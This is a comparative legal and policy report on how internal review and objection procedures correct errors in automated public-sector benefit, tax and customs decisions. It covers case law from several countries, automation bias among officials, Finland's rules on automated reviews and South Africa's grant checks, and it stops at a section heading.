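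The American rule is harder to apply to a full reconsideration, where the reviewer makes a fresh decision and may find better grounds for it. But the reviewer should then say in the decision which reasons are new. Suppose that the program refused a claim because of income, and the reviewer agrees with the claimant that the income figure was wrong but finds that she does not meet a residence condition. She has had no chance to answer the residence point, so she should hear about it before the reviewer decides. Whether new reasons can also make the first decision valid depends on the country and on what was wrong with that decision.

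*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which uses California's food aid programme as its test case, warns that explanations of benefit decisions may look plausible but misstate the legal conditions for receiving the benefit. Applicants can hardly be expected to notice such errors, and a reviewer can find them only by comparing the explanation with the statute as well as with the computer's output.

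### What people get when they ask

In practice, the French rights to information have produced very little. Ducros and colleagues tested them in 2023 by asking about 14 algorithms that public and private bodies used, from one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. For each, they relied on up to three rights: to the logic behind a decision, to the rules of the algorithm, and to its source code. They received only six substantive answers, five of which were refusals. The only success among the 14 came from Pôle emploi, the public employment agency, which disclosed the source code of a program that prioritises emails from job seekers. The sample is too small to give a reliable success rate.

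The team then studied 163 judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 that mentioned the French duty to give notice. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands for repayment, and the same lawyer acted in 90% of the cases. Claimants suspected that a risk score had led the agency to inspect them. Courts annulled only one decision because the notice was missing. Claimants won more than 60 of the other cases at least in part, but on other grounds.

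The courts usually reasoned that the score had only triggered an inspection, after which an official decided to recover the money. In 37 judgments, they treated the notice as a formality that did not affect whether the decision was lawful. In five, they criticised the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had played a part. That criticism is hard to defend, because the purpose of the notice is to tell people that an algorithm was involved. The distinction between inspection and decision is more reasonable, since someone who received too much money still owes it however the agency chose her file. But it leaves her with no way to find out why the agency chose it.

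Secrecy is another obstacle. According to the Defender of Rights, the French commission that handles disputes about access to administrative documents refused to release the model behind the family allowance funds' risk score, fearing that people could use the variables and weights to evade checks. It allowed the release of variables from models no longer in use. These may help researchers look for bias, but they come too late to help most of the people those models selected.

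In the United States, disclosure helped claimants win K.W. v. Armstrong. Adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged cuts to their support under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state calculated each person's budget with a formula, which it initially treated as a trade secret. Once the claimants had the formula, they could show that it relied on unreliable data, which they could not have learned from their budget letters. In 2016 a federal court held that the state had denied them due process. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists the case among several in which claimants got full access to the evidence and succeeded. It also lists a dispute in which California reversed mass lockouts from benefits even though the claimants had no such access, so disclosure is not always necessary.

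Spain's Supreme Court has even ordered the release of source code. Electricity suppliers there use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bills. Configuration errors in the program affected thousands of vulnerable people, according to *COMENTARIO TRANSPARENCIA ALGORITIMCA* (2025), a university commentary. In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation, asked the ministry for information about the program. It won access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code. Two lower courts upheld the refusal, citing copyright and the risk that attackers could use the code to reach connected tax and social security databases.

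The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025) overturned this. The court held that access to public information is a constitutional right and especially important when computers decide on social benefits. People may sometimes need the source code to check that a program follows the law. OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* adds that the state cannot use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

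The judgment came seven years after Civio's request, too late for anyone with a month to contest a refusal. Source code also does not show what data the program used in a particular case. It is more useful to an organisation looking for an error that affects many people. A specification is easier to read, but it describes what the program ought to do, so a reviewer who relies on it may miss a mistake in the code.

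Other countries balance transparency and secrecy differently. In another of Conticelli's examples, a local authority refuses Ms Tramp a licence for a newspaper kiosk on the advice of an AI system. It tells her only that a licence would be against the public interest, and will not disclose the program. Austrian law would entitle her to an explanation she can understand, but perhaps not to the source code. Italian courts put transparency ahead of commercial secrecy, while American courts generally protect the private companies that develop such programs.

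### Explaining a learned model

When a decision uses a learned model, a reviewer can still recover the data about the person, the version of the model, the score and the threshold. The reviewer can also change one input at a time and run the model again. If removing a late rent payment from the data lowers the score below the threshold for an inspection, the payment contributed to the decision to inspect.

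French law entitles people to the weights that an algorithm applied to their situation, but the Defender of Rights doubts that an authority can supply them for a machine-learning model. The Defender cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who thinks that current methods can show them only approximately. A neural network may have millions of weights, and none represents a fact such as late rent, so even a developer who prints them all can only estimate how much each fact counted. The Defender therefore questions whether French authorities may use machine-learning models even to help an official decide.

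Some AI systems can generate written explanations of their decisions, but *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that these explanations may be persuasive without accurately describing how the system works. This can worsen automation bias, because a reviewer who reads a fluent justification may see no need to check the file.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a good explanation requires in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the use of her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because people could not easily understand them. Explaining how different data would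 have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The same right applies in principle to a public authority that decides by computer alone. But an explanation of how different data would have changed the result can be accurate and still hide a mistake. In the averaging example, the agency could truthfully tell the woman that she would owe nothing if her annual income had been 3,900 or less, because the average would then have been no more than 150 a fortnight. She could understand this and still not know that the program had divided her income by 26. The reviewer therefore needs the full calculation, even if the claimant gets a simpler explanation.

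Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies if the authority relied on a system the Act classes as high-risk, which can include systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She cannot use Article 86 if other EU law already gives her the same right. Article 86 also covers decisions in which an official played a real part, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. But like Italy's AI statute, it probably does not cover fixed-rule programs such as the one that averaged the woman's income.

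Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. The proposal would postpone the definition of a high-risk system but not Article 86, whose right to an explanation depends on that definition. If the definition applies later than Article 86, an authority could argue that a claimant has to wait for her explanation.

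## Who reviews the decision, and how freely they can depart from the computer

A reviewer needs the power to change the computer's result as well as the ability to see how it was reached. Authorities generally handle requests about automated decisions through the same procedure as other requests, and people seem to expect this. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI ethics. The respondents disagreed about what it means to contest an algorithm's decision, but thought it required the same processes as contesting a human one.

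A reviewer usually receives the file, hears the person, establishes the facts, applies the law and records the result. A correction can fail at any of these steps, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with computers.

### Getting the request to a reviewer

Someone at the authority first has to recognise a letter or call as a request for review. In the Connor case, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) filed the request as unsorted post and took months to decide it.

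The department has also deliberately added a step before review. CPAG's *Mandatory Reconsideration in 2024* (2024) describes how this worked for attendance allowance, the main disability benefit for people over state pension age. In guidance from April 2023, the department told staff to respond to review requests by first offering an "explanation call". In the call, an official usually repeats the reasons for the decision and asks whether the claimant now accepts it. If she does, the department does not register her request, so she never gets the review decision she would need in order to appeal.

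An adviser from RNIB, a charity for blind and partially sighted people, requested a review in writing for one claimant. The department phoned him instead of reviewing the decision, and he said he saw no point in going on. The adviser persisted, the department eventually issued a review decision, and the man won his allowance on appeal. Another adviser's letter said that the claimant did not want a call, but the department called her anyway.

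An explanation can clear up a misunderstanding without a review, which is presumably why the department likes these calls. But its own general guidance distinguishes a request to look at a decision again from a request for clarification. CPAG thinks the calls probably break the law when they replace a review. They would be riskier still after an automated decision, because the official would be reading out reasons that nobody had checked, and the claimant could easily mistake the call for the human review.

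### Hearing the person

Dutch law requires the authority to hold a hearing before it decides on an objection, according to *Notice of objection*, a guide by the law firm Law & More. Exceptions apply, for instance, if the objection is plainly unfounded or the authority grants it in full. In tax cases, the objector has to ask for the hearing. A German tax office should discuss the case with an objector who asks for this. Since 2024, Chinese reviewers using the ordinary procedure have had to hear the parties in person, online or by phone.

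British benefit claimants have no right to a hearing at the review stage. Mullen notes that in some internal reviews, the person contributes nothing beyond the request. He also cites Roy Sainsbury, who studied British social security and was concerned that reviews deny claimants a chance to take part and to be treated with respect.

A conversation can be especially useful after an automated decision because the person may not know which facts about her case matter. The woman in the averaging example might write only that the debt is wrong. If a reviewer asked when she stopped working, her answer would reveal the error. A form with a box for "new evidence" probably wouldn't prompt her to mention the date.

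### Finding the facts

The reviewer then needs evidence, which British reviewers have not been very good at finding. Mullen observes that decisive evidence often emerges for the first time at the tribunal. The department has argued in its defence that tribunals overturn its decisions mainly because they see new evidence. It has not published figures to support this, and a parliamentary committee was not convinced. Even if the department is right, its reviewers could have asked for the evidence earlier.

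The Social Security Advisory Committee, which advises the government, recommended that the department consider whether its time limits gave claimants enough opportunity to send evidence. The government rejected this in DWP's *Detailed response from the government to the SSAC mandatory reconsideration report*, although it agreed that reviewers need enough evidence. In January 2022, a witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that the department had begun to gather evidence itself during reconsiderations, but called this a small change.

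British immigration reviews normally exclude all new evidence. This restriction makes some sense if the applicant had a fair chance to send everything the first time, but much less if a program took the data from other agencies, because the person may never have had a reason to send anything.

A reviewer may also be unable to correct another agency's data at the source. Dutch authorities normally have to use the official population register for facts such as a person's address, but they can depart from it if they report their doubts about an entry. Without a rule like this, a reviewer might tell the person to have the register corrected first, while the deadline for her objection or appeal keeps running.

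### How much the reviewer may reconsider

Once the facts are clear, the reviewer applies the law. Legal systems differ in how much of the first decision she can reopen.

| Procedure | What the reviewer considers | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch objection | Facts, law and discretion afresh, normally as they stand at the time of the review | Yes |
| German objection | Whether the decision was lawful and expedient | Yes |
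| Chinese reconsideration | Whether the decision was lawful and appropriate | Yes, but the authority under review cannot collect more in its own defence |
| Bavarian objection in a municipality's own affairs, second stage | Only whether the decision was lawful | Yes |
| British immigration review | Whether an official made a case-working error | Normally no |

Dutch reviewers have the most freedom because, in De Bellis's terms, their review is *de novo* (from the beginning) and *ex nunc* (on present facts). They can use payslips that arrive late even when the debt is for a past year and present circumstances are irrelevant.

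The German test of expediency matters where an authority has a choice. The authority may have the power to close a market stall, for example, but the reviewer may think a warning would be enough. The test does little to help someone challenging a fully automated decision, because section 35a allows such decisions only where the authority has no discretion. It matters more when an official has relied on a computer's recommendation.

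In China, the reviewing authority can also change a decision if the facts were unclear and it has since established them. This power may be useful when a program has flagged a taxpayer on weak evidence, because the reviewer can settle the matter without sending it back.

Reviewers may also have to decide whether they can depart from a rule in the software. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, argues that authorities increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design the program. Some of the program's rules come from statute, which a reviewer has to follow, and others come from the authority's own policy. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act, in an English text published by the tax administration (Belastingdienst), defines a policy rule as a general rule for weighing interests, establishing facts or interpreting legislation. Dutch authorities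 must depart from such a rule if special circumstances would make its effects disproportionate. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a threshold in the program comes from statute or policy, but the screen may not show this.

### What a legality check can miss

In Bavaria, if someone objects to a decision in a municipality's own affairs, such as a local charge, the municipality first reconsiders it in full. If the municipality refuses to change the decision, the supervising authority takes over and considers only whether the decision was lawful.

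Whether such a check would find wrong data depends on what counts as unlawful. Suppose an employer reports a salary of 3,200 instead of 2,300, and a program correctly calculates a charge from the wrong figure. Under German law, the charge is unlawful because the person doesn't owe that amount, so the supervising authority should correct it.

English courts are stricter about which factual errors count in judicial review. A mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful, but normally only if the true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the mistake mattered to the outcome, and the person challenging the decision was not responsible for it. A reviewer applying a similar test to the 3,200 salary would find a genuine report from an employer, the right threshold and correct arithmetic, and might well see nothing wrong unless she was allowed to look at the payslips.

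A legality check can be better at catching a faulty method. In the averaging example, the law requires using the income from each fortnight, but the program used an annual average. A lawyer could spot this mismatch without knowing anything about the woman's job.

### Entering a different result

Several legal systems require that a human be able to overrule the computer. Italian officials even have a duty not to accept an algorithm's output passively, according to Ferrari Zumbini. Estonia encourages automation but requires human intervention when an algorithm cannot ensure that a decision is correct. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output.

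None of this ensures that the office software has a place to enter the new result. In the averaging example, the reviewer wants to record no income for 13 fortnights. If the program has a single field for annual income, entering 26,000 produces the debt again. Entering zero removes the debt but falsely records no income for the whole year. She could cancel the debt by hand, but it may come back the next time the program imports data from the tax office. To prevent this, the authority would need a way to enter a result that later calculations cannot overwrite.

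Little published evidence exists on how often software blocks a correction. A British case, Johnson (2020), shows how law and software can together block one. Universal credit, the main means-tested benefit, counts wages in monthly periods. Some claimants whose payday fell near a weekend received two months' wages in one period and none in the next, so their benefit swung up and down. The department argued that an exception would be costly and would undermine its automated system. The Court of Appeal found the department's failure to solve the problem irrational. But it also read the regulations as requiring the result the software produced, so a reviewer who agreed with the claimants could not have helped them.

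Software can also discourage corrections without preventing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from reviewing a benefit claim, and nobody's income depended on the answers. Still, a reviewer who can confirm a decision with one click but has to complete four screens to change it faces a similar temptation to leave errors uncorrected.

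### Who the reviewer is

Many systems try to keep the first decision-maker out of the review. In Canada, a different official reconsiders an employment insurance decision. Dutch law prevents an official who made a decision on the authority's behalf from deciding an objection to it.

Rules that require a different person to review a decision may exclude nobody when a computer made the first decision, because any official counts as a different person from the computer, even the one who wrote the rule in dispute. Dutch law also limits the role that people involved in preparing a decision can play in the hearing. A court could perhaps apply this limit to the person who specified the program, but it would be safer to state this in the legislation.

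If a taxpayer disputes a decision, Swedish tax law requires a specially qualified official who has not dealt with the question before to reconsider it, unless the question is simple. This exception makes sensible use of experienced staff, but an automated mistake can look simple. A wrong figure on a tax return may need only a quick correction, or it may be the first sign of a fault in the program.

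Dutch authorities can ask an advisory committee to consider an objection. The committee has at least three members, and its chair must come from outside the authority. The authority makes the final decision and must give reasons if it departs from the advice. One municipality's rules, published in the official gazette (Officiële bekendmakingen, 2018), let the committee hear both the objector and the authority. The chair can also consult experts and invite them to the hearing, which could help if no member understands the program. But the municipal executive must approve any cost beforehand, so the authority defending the decision can refuse to fund the experts.

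In Germany, outside tax and some other fields, the office that made a decision can first correct it. If it does not, the next higher authority usually decides on the objection. That authority is separate from the official who made the decision, but it may not be independent of the software. If every office in the country uses the same program, the higher authority may have ordered it, and may find it more embarrassing to admit the program is wrong than the local office would.

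British experience suggests that separating reviewers from the original decision-makers does not help much without training. Benefit reviewers generally work alongside the officials whose decisions they review, which Mullen thinks may make them less objective. The Home Office set up a separate team in Manchester for immigration reviews, but staffed it with junior and temporary staff who had little or no experience of immigration law. Inspectors found that reviewers had caught only ten of the twenty wrong decisions in a sample of refusals made inside the country. A later inspection found that the handling of these cases had improved considerably.

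Reviewers of automated decisions also need technical knowledge. In *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, Alshehri (2025) names lack of expertise as one of three main obstacles for British review bodies, along with lack of transparency and gaps in regulation.

Policy Exchange's *Lapse of Judgment*, a think tank report, proposes moving benefit reconsiderations out of the department and having judicial case workers at the Ministry of Justice lead them. The case workers would have less reason to protect the department's decisions, but they would be further from the people who can explain and repair its software.

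### The 80% figure

In May 2017, the DWP disclosed that one of its performance indicators for mandatory reconsiderations was that "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". Disability Rights UK's *DWP has 80% targets for refusing benefit reconsiderations* (2017) reported that the department had upheld 87.5% in the year to March. In *mandatory reconsiderations and the rule of law* (2017), the retired judge Brooke called the indicator an outrageous interference with the rule of law because managers use such figures to judge civil servants' work and promotion prospects.

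The department denied that it had a target. In July the minister Mordaunt (2017), in *Social Security Benefits*, told parliament that the department used the figure to assess the accuracy of benefit decisions. In November the parliamentary committee on work and pensions wrote to the department with its concerns. The committee had heard of "pressure to turn out numbers" and of reviewers who rubber-stamped decisions, according to Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process*. Another minister, Newton (2017), in *Social Security Benefits*, replied in December that the figure only helped to identify areas where first decisions might be poor. She said the department would check quality in other ways because the figure had caused anxiety and confusion.

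The share of decisions upheld measures the quality of first decisions only if reviewers find the mistakes, because a team that confirmed every decision without reading it would score 100%. If reviewers do find them, the department's explanation makes sense. A high share then means that the first decisions were mostly right, and a low share in one office suggests that its staff need training.

The exchange produced no evidence that any reviewer upheld a particular decision because of the figure, though at least one person who knew about it probably hesitated over a borderline case. Pressure to finish cases quickly may have mattered as much, because confirming a decision usually takes less work than changing it.

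JUSTICE later concluded that reconsideration was no longer the "rubber stamping exercise" it had once been, at least for the two main disability and sickness benefits. Claimants have since found this harder to judge, because in May 2022 the department began sending standard letters after reconsidering decisions on Personal Independence Payment, one of the two benefits. According to CPAG, the letters gave the claimant's points score but no individual reasons. The department said that the first decision already contained the detailed reasoning and that shorter letters were easier to understand. But a claimant who has sent new medical evidence cannot tell from such a letter whether anyone read the evidence.

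### Automation bias among officials

A reviewer with full powers and plenty of time may still trust the computer too much, a tendency known as automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 research by Skitka and colleagues on simulated flying. People with an automated aid followed recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in public decisions in three Dutch experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants considered which teacher should lose a contract. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that conflicted with it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

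This does not show that they trusted the algorithm the right amount, since they may have relied too heavily on both kinds of advice. In the second experiment, people also followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert.

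Later evidence also suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's online task platform, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Where experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker.

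This is fairly encouraging for internal review, since reviewers are more like the experts than the online workers. But a junior official with a long queue of cases may also have reason to finish quickly, so formal expertise may not be enough.

### Does an objection make a difference?

Most of this research concerns people who see a computer's advice before they decide. A reviewer, however, considers a decision that has already been made and that someone has said is wrong. None of the experiments described above gave an official an objection letter, so it is unclear how far their results apply to reviews.

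Automation bias is likely to be weaker in a review, because the objection gives the reviewer a reason to look for a mistake and may identify where it is. The conflicting information in the Dutch experiments had a somewhat similar role, so they are a better guide to review than studies in which nothing contradicts the computer. However, an official may discount an objection because it comes from someone who wants money or a permit. The objection may also be vague, as when a claimant says that she cannot possibly owe this much.

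Other pressures make the reviewer less likely to decide in the person's favor. She sees the computer's result as her own authority's official position, which is harder to reject than a suggestion. She may also know that most objections fail and expect this one to fail too.

*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) used a design that could help answer this question. It compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on a task in which each participant tried to identify ten aircraft. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI and could change their minds. The experimenters varied whether the advice was correct and how confidently it was presented. This design measures how easily advice changes a judgement that someone has already formed. To study internal review, researchers could give real reviewers the same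 disputed files. Half the reviewers would see the computer's result at the start, and the other half would see it only after recording their own view.

Authorities can act without waiting for that experiment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several known remedies for automation bias, including having the person make an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation, keeping the workload manageable, and requiring a written reason for agreeing with the computer as well as for disagreeing. It also suggests checking a sample of the cases in which people agreed.

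The first remedy is awkward to apply in a review because the objection usually mentions the disputed result. But a reviewer can still work out the claimant's income from the payslips before looking at the figure the program used. If the two differ, the reviewer has to explain the difference before confirming the decision.

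## When the review is itself automated

An authority that has automated its first decisions can save more by automating reviews too. Finland banned this in 2023 but soon made exceptions for tax and customs. In South Africa, people who appealed after being refused a small monthly grant faced much the same automated checks again, and in 2025 a court ruled the checks unconstitutional.

### The Finnish ban and its exceptions

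Section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Suomen säädöskokoelma) bans fully automated answers to requests for rectification or their equivalents. Software may still gather documents for an official, or even suggest an answer.

The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022) accompanied the general reform and proposed exceptions to it for tax and customs. The Tax Administration was already granting some requests automatically. It makes more than 16 million tax decisions a year, and computers alone make about 5 million of the 5.5 million income tax decisions for individuals. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found this automation unlawful because it had no precise basis in legislation.

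Under the bill, a computer may grant a request that contains a new claim or new evidence if the person gets everything she asked for. The customs exception took effect on 1 January 2024, eight months after the ban. According to Finnish Customs, an official issues every answer that refuses a request or deviates from it.

To get an automatic answer, the person has to enter her claim and the facts behind it in an online service or form that the system can read. If she writes a letter, in practice a human will read it. The program checks whether it can verify the claim, and passes the request to an official if a figure is unusually large or small or if the person's data do not match the authority's. The authority may keep these criteria secret. It may also send officials a random sample of requests to check the quality of the automated answers.

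Customs has used automation for some requests to cancel import declarations since September 2024. The program can grant a request that includes the number of a replacement declaration or a statement of reasons from the customer. Customs treats these requests as requests for review, so a customer can contest a refusal only by appealing to the administrative court. Because the customer has no later chance to reach a human at Customs, there is good reason to have an official issue the refusals.

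The government's main argument for treating approvals and refusals differently was that a person who gets everything she asked for loses no legal protection and gets her answer sooner. Tax law already made a similar distinction. The Tax Administration could grant a taxpayer's request itself, but only an adjustment board, which has to sit with its prescribed members, could refuse one. A computer could therefore take over the Tax Administration's part without replacing the board.

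### Who can lose from an automatic "yes"

The review program compares its answer with what the person requested, which may be less than she is entitled to. Suppose a taxpayer forgot to claim two deductions and then requests only one of them in the review. The program grants the request in full and closes the case. An official reading the same file might notice the second deduction, but might also miss it if busy.

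Other taxpayers lose if the program accepts false claims, which is presumably why the selection criteria are secret. An honest person can also lose if the authority later discovers that it granted her request by mistake and demands the money back. Anyone else harmed by the answer, such as the other parent in a dispute over an allowance, keeps the right to a human review.

A public unit that represents the state, the municipalities and other recipients of tax can also request a review of a tax decision, often because it thinks the tax is too low. Granting such a request automatically would mean making an automated decision against the taxpayer. The bill therefore sends all the unit's requests to the adjustment board and excludes similar requests in customs cases from automation.

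A request that the authority can grant only in part also goes to a human official. If a taxpayer claims €900 in travel costs and the program can verify only €600, it is not allowed to grant the €600 and refuse the rest. This protects her from an automated refusal, but she has to wait for the undisputed €600. A legislature could let the program pay that part at once and leave the other €300 to an official. It would have to make clear that the case was still open, or some people would mistake the payment for the final decision.

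In two situations, it is less clear what counts as a "yes". If someone files no tax return, the Tax Administration estimates her tax, and she can contest the estimate by sending the return late. The bill lets a computer cancel the estimate and assess her again, but the new assessment may not give her the result she wanted. At Customs, an official sometimes assesses the facts and sends the customer a proposal, which the computer can confirm if the customer accepts it or does not reply in time. An official has considered the case, but a customer who never saw the proposal is treated as having accepted it.

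### South Africa's repeated checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had lost their income in the pandemic. The grant now pays R370 a month, less than half the food poverty line of R855. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks banks whether more than R624 came into the person's account that month. Since 2022, applicants have had to apply online.

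The bank check began as a way to correct mistakes. A SASSA manager said in an interview reported by May (2026) in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* that the databases were out of date and had wrongly excluded many people. Tax records, for instance, could be 18 months old. SASSA therefore experimented with bank data in appeals, to reassess applications it had rejected, and then decided to use the same check for first decisions. People wrongly listed as employed in the databases could now benefit from the bank data at once, but an appeal no longer added a different source of information.

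Buhle Sibya lost her grant in January 2023 because the bank check found additional income. She told the court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. When a claimant said that a bank record was wrong, SASSA's IT department and the bank's IT staff checked whether the program had made a mistake. The manager thought errors were unlikely because the program only adds up deposits. But Sibya was not disputing the addition, and repeating it could not reveal that one of the deposits was for a funeral.

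She could not easily have explained this on appeal either. People had 90 days to appeal, also online, to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints, but they could not submit evidence they had not provided with their application.

Westerdale, in *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant*, reported in 2024 that independent professionals on the tribunal were responsible for deciding SRD grant appeals, so the appeals were not formally automated. But the department had received roughly 10 million appeals. If they all came in one year, the panellists would have had to decide about 40,000 every working day, so they can hardly have read each file. The department attributed the low success rate to better data checks.

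### The High Court judgment and the figures

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court with statements from 79 claimants. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour and struck down the rules behind the database and bank checks (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). The judge held that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, which would exclude a contribution to a funeral. He also concluded that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The government said it needed the checks to prevent fraud and mistaken payments.

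The government conceded that the appeal was too narrow but argued that a wider one, with new evidence and a complete rehearing, would correct wrongful refusals and resolve conflicts between the databases and the banks. Twala found this insufficient because people would wait too long between applying and getting a result on appeal. He removed the word "not" from the rule that appellants "may not" submit new evidence, and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices.

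The figures in the dispute measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Eligible people whom the checks wrongly rejected | 2021 research report quoted by Twala |
| About 2% | Appeals that succeeded | Department's figure, reported by Westerdale |
| 18.3 million | People poor enough to qualify | Government estimate quoted by Twala |
| 10.5 million | People the government budgeted for | Twala |

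The report estimated that the checks had rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, so the 35% is the share of eligible people rejected, not the share of refusals that were wrong. According to the report, these people might have accounted for almost all the rejections at the time. If the estimate is roughly right, an appeal that succeeds in 2% of cases leaves most of the errors uncorrected. However, the estimate is from 2021 and relied partly on discussions with officials about how old their data were. The gap between 18.3 million and 10.5 million is a poor measure of wrongful refusals because it also includes people who never applied, perhaps because they had no phone.

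The High Court allowed the government to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (GroundUp, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the campaigners cited a 33% database error rate and a 99% rejection rate for appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*).

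The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the grant. The appeal suspends the High Court's orders, so the old rules still apply. Meanwhile, SASSA has contracted six banks to run similar checks until July 2027 for other grants, including those for disability and old age.

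### Language models in review work

A language model is a learned model that can read and write text. It could help with a review by sorting letters, summarising a file or drafting the reply. It could also recommend whether the person should win.

Authorities have started to use AI to sort incoming letters and to help decide appeals. By early 2025 the British Department for Work and Pensions was using it to read "whitemail", the category of mail where Michael Connor's request got stuck, and to pick out letters from vulnerable claimants. In 2024 Nevada planned an AI system to read transcripts of unemployment benefit appeals and recommend a ruling for a human referee to check.

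Software that only helps with the file leaves the decision to the reviewer, but it can still affect the result. A sorting program that mistakes a request for a general complaint may keep it from reaching a reviewer. In the Australian averaging example, a summary might give the woman's annual income correctly but omit the one fact that mattered, the date she lost her job. Linking each statement to the original document would help the reviewer check the summary's accuracy, but would not reveal such omissions.

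Automation bias is a much greater risk if a program drafts a complete refusal before the reviewer opens the file, because she then starts with a proposed outcome. If she decides first and then asks the program to write the letter, she can compare the draft with her own reasons.

An authority could test such a tool on old requests that experienced reviewers examined carefully. The authority should count how often a summary omits a decisive fact, and report wrong refusals separately from wrong grants. If reviewers refused 95% of the requests, a tool that always recommends refusal would agree with them in 95% of cases and could still be useless. The time a tool saves is weak evidence of the quality of the reviews.

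### A second program or a human hearing

A well-designed second program might find errors faster than a tired official, and it could check decisions that nobody has contested. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and that a second program finds 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions. It would flag 4,500 wrong decisions and 1,900 correct ones. Officials who read those 6,400 files would find errors in about 70% of them, including many errors that the people affected had not noticed.

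The 90% is plausible only if the two programs tend to make different mistakes. A second program with the same data and the same definition of income will usually repeat the first one's errors, even if another company wrote it. The South African bank check could correct some refusals because it used information that the databases lacked. Its later history suggests that this independence is hard to preserve, because a check that works well in reviews will probably be useful for first decisions too. Once the authority moves it there, the review needs a new source of information.

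The other position is that a person deserves a human hearing however accurate the program is. Part of the argument is that a program can miss facts its designers did not anticipate. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review, the South African checks miss the context of informal livelihoods. A better form could ask about funeral money, but the next misunderstanding may be about a loan or cash held for a neighbour. This part of the argument would weaken if programs became good at asking questions and understanding the answers.

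The rest of the argument does not depend on accuracy. Someone who loses the money she lives on may reasonably expect a person to consider what she said and take responsibility for refusing her. But a claimant who has no food may prefer a correct answer today to a respectful hearing in three months.

The Finnish tax office does not seem to wrong people when a computer quickly grants everything they asked for. The duty to provide a human hearing therefore seems to apply mainly to refusals, including partial ones. To fulfil it, a human reviewer needs time to read the file and permission to accept new evidence. The South African tribunal illustrates that a human presence alone is not enough.

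The most sensible arrangement is probably to let programs find likely errors and grant the clear requests, while officials decide the rest. But if programs have already granted every clear request, most of those that reach officials will be weak or complicated, which would reinforce any expectation that objections fail. Finland's random samples could help if they regularly gave the same officials some well-founded requests.

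## How often review corrects errors

About 2% of South African grant appeals succeeded. This figure is a change rate, the share of completed reviews that alter the first decision. An authority can calculate it from its own files, but it excludes people who never asked for a review. A 2% rate could mean that reviewers missed most of the errors, or that nearly all the contested decisions were right. In South Africa, an estimate of wrongful refusals makes the second explanation hard to believe, but few authorities have such an estimate.

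### Why a change rate is not an accuracy rate

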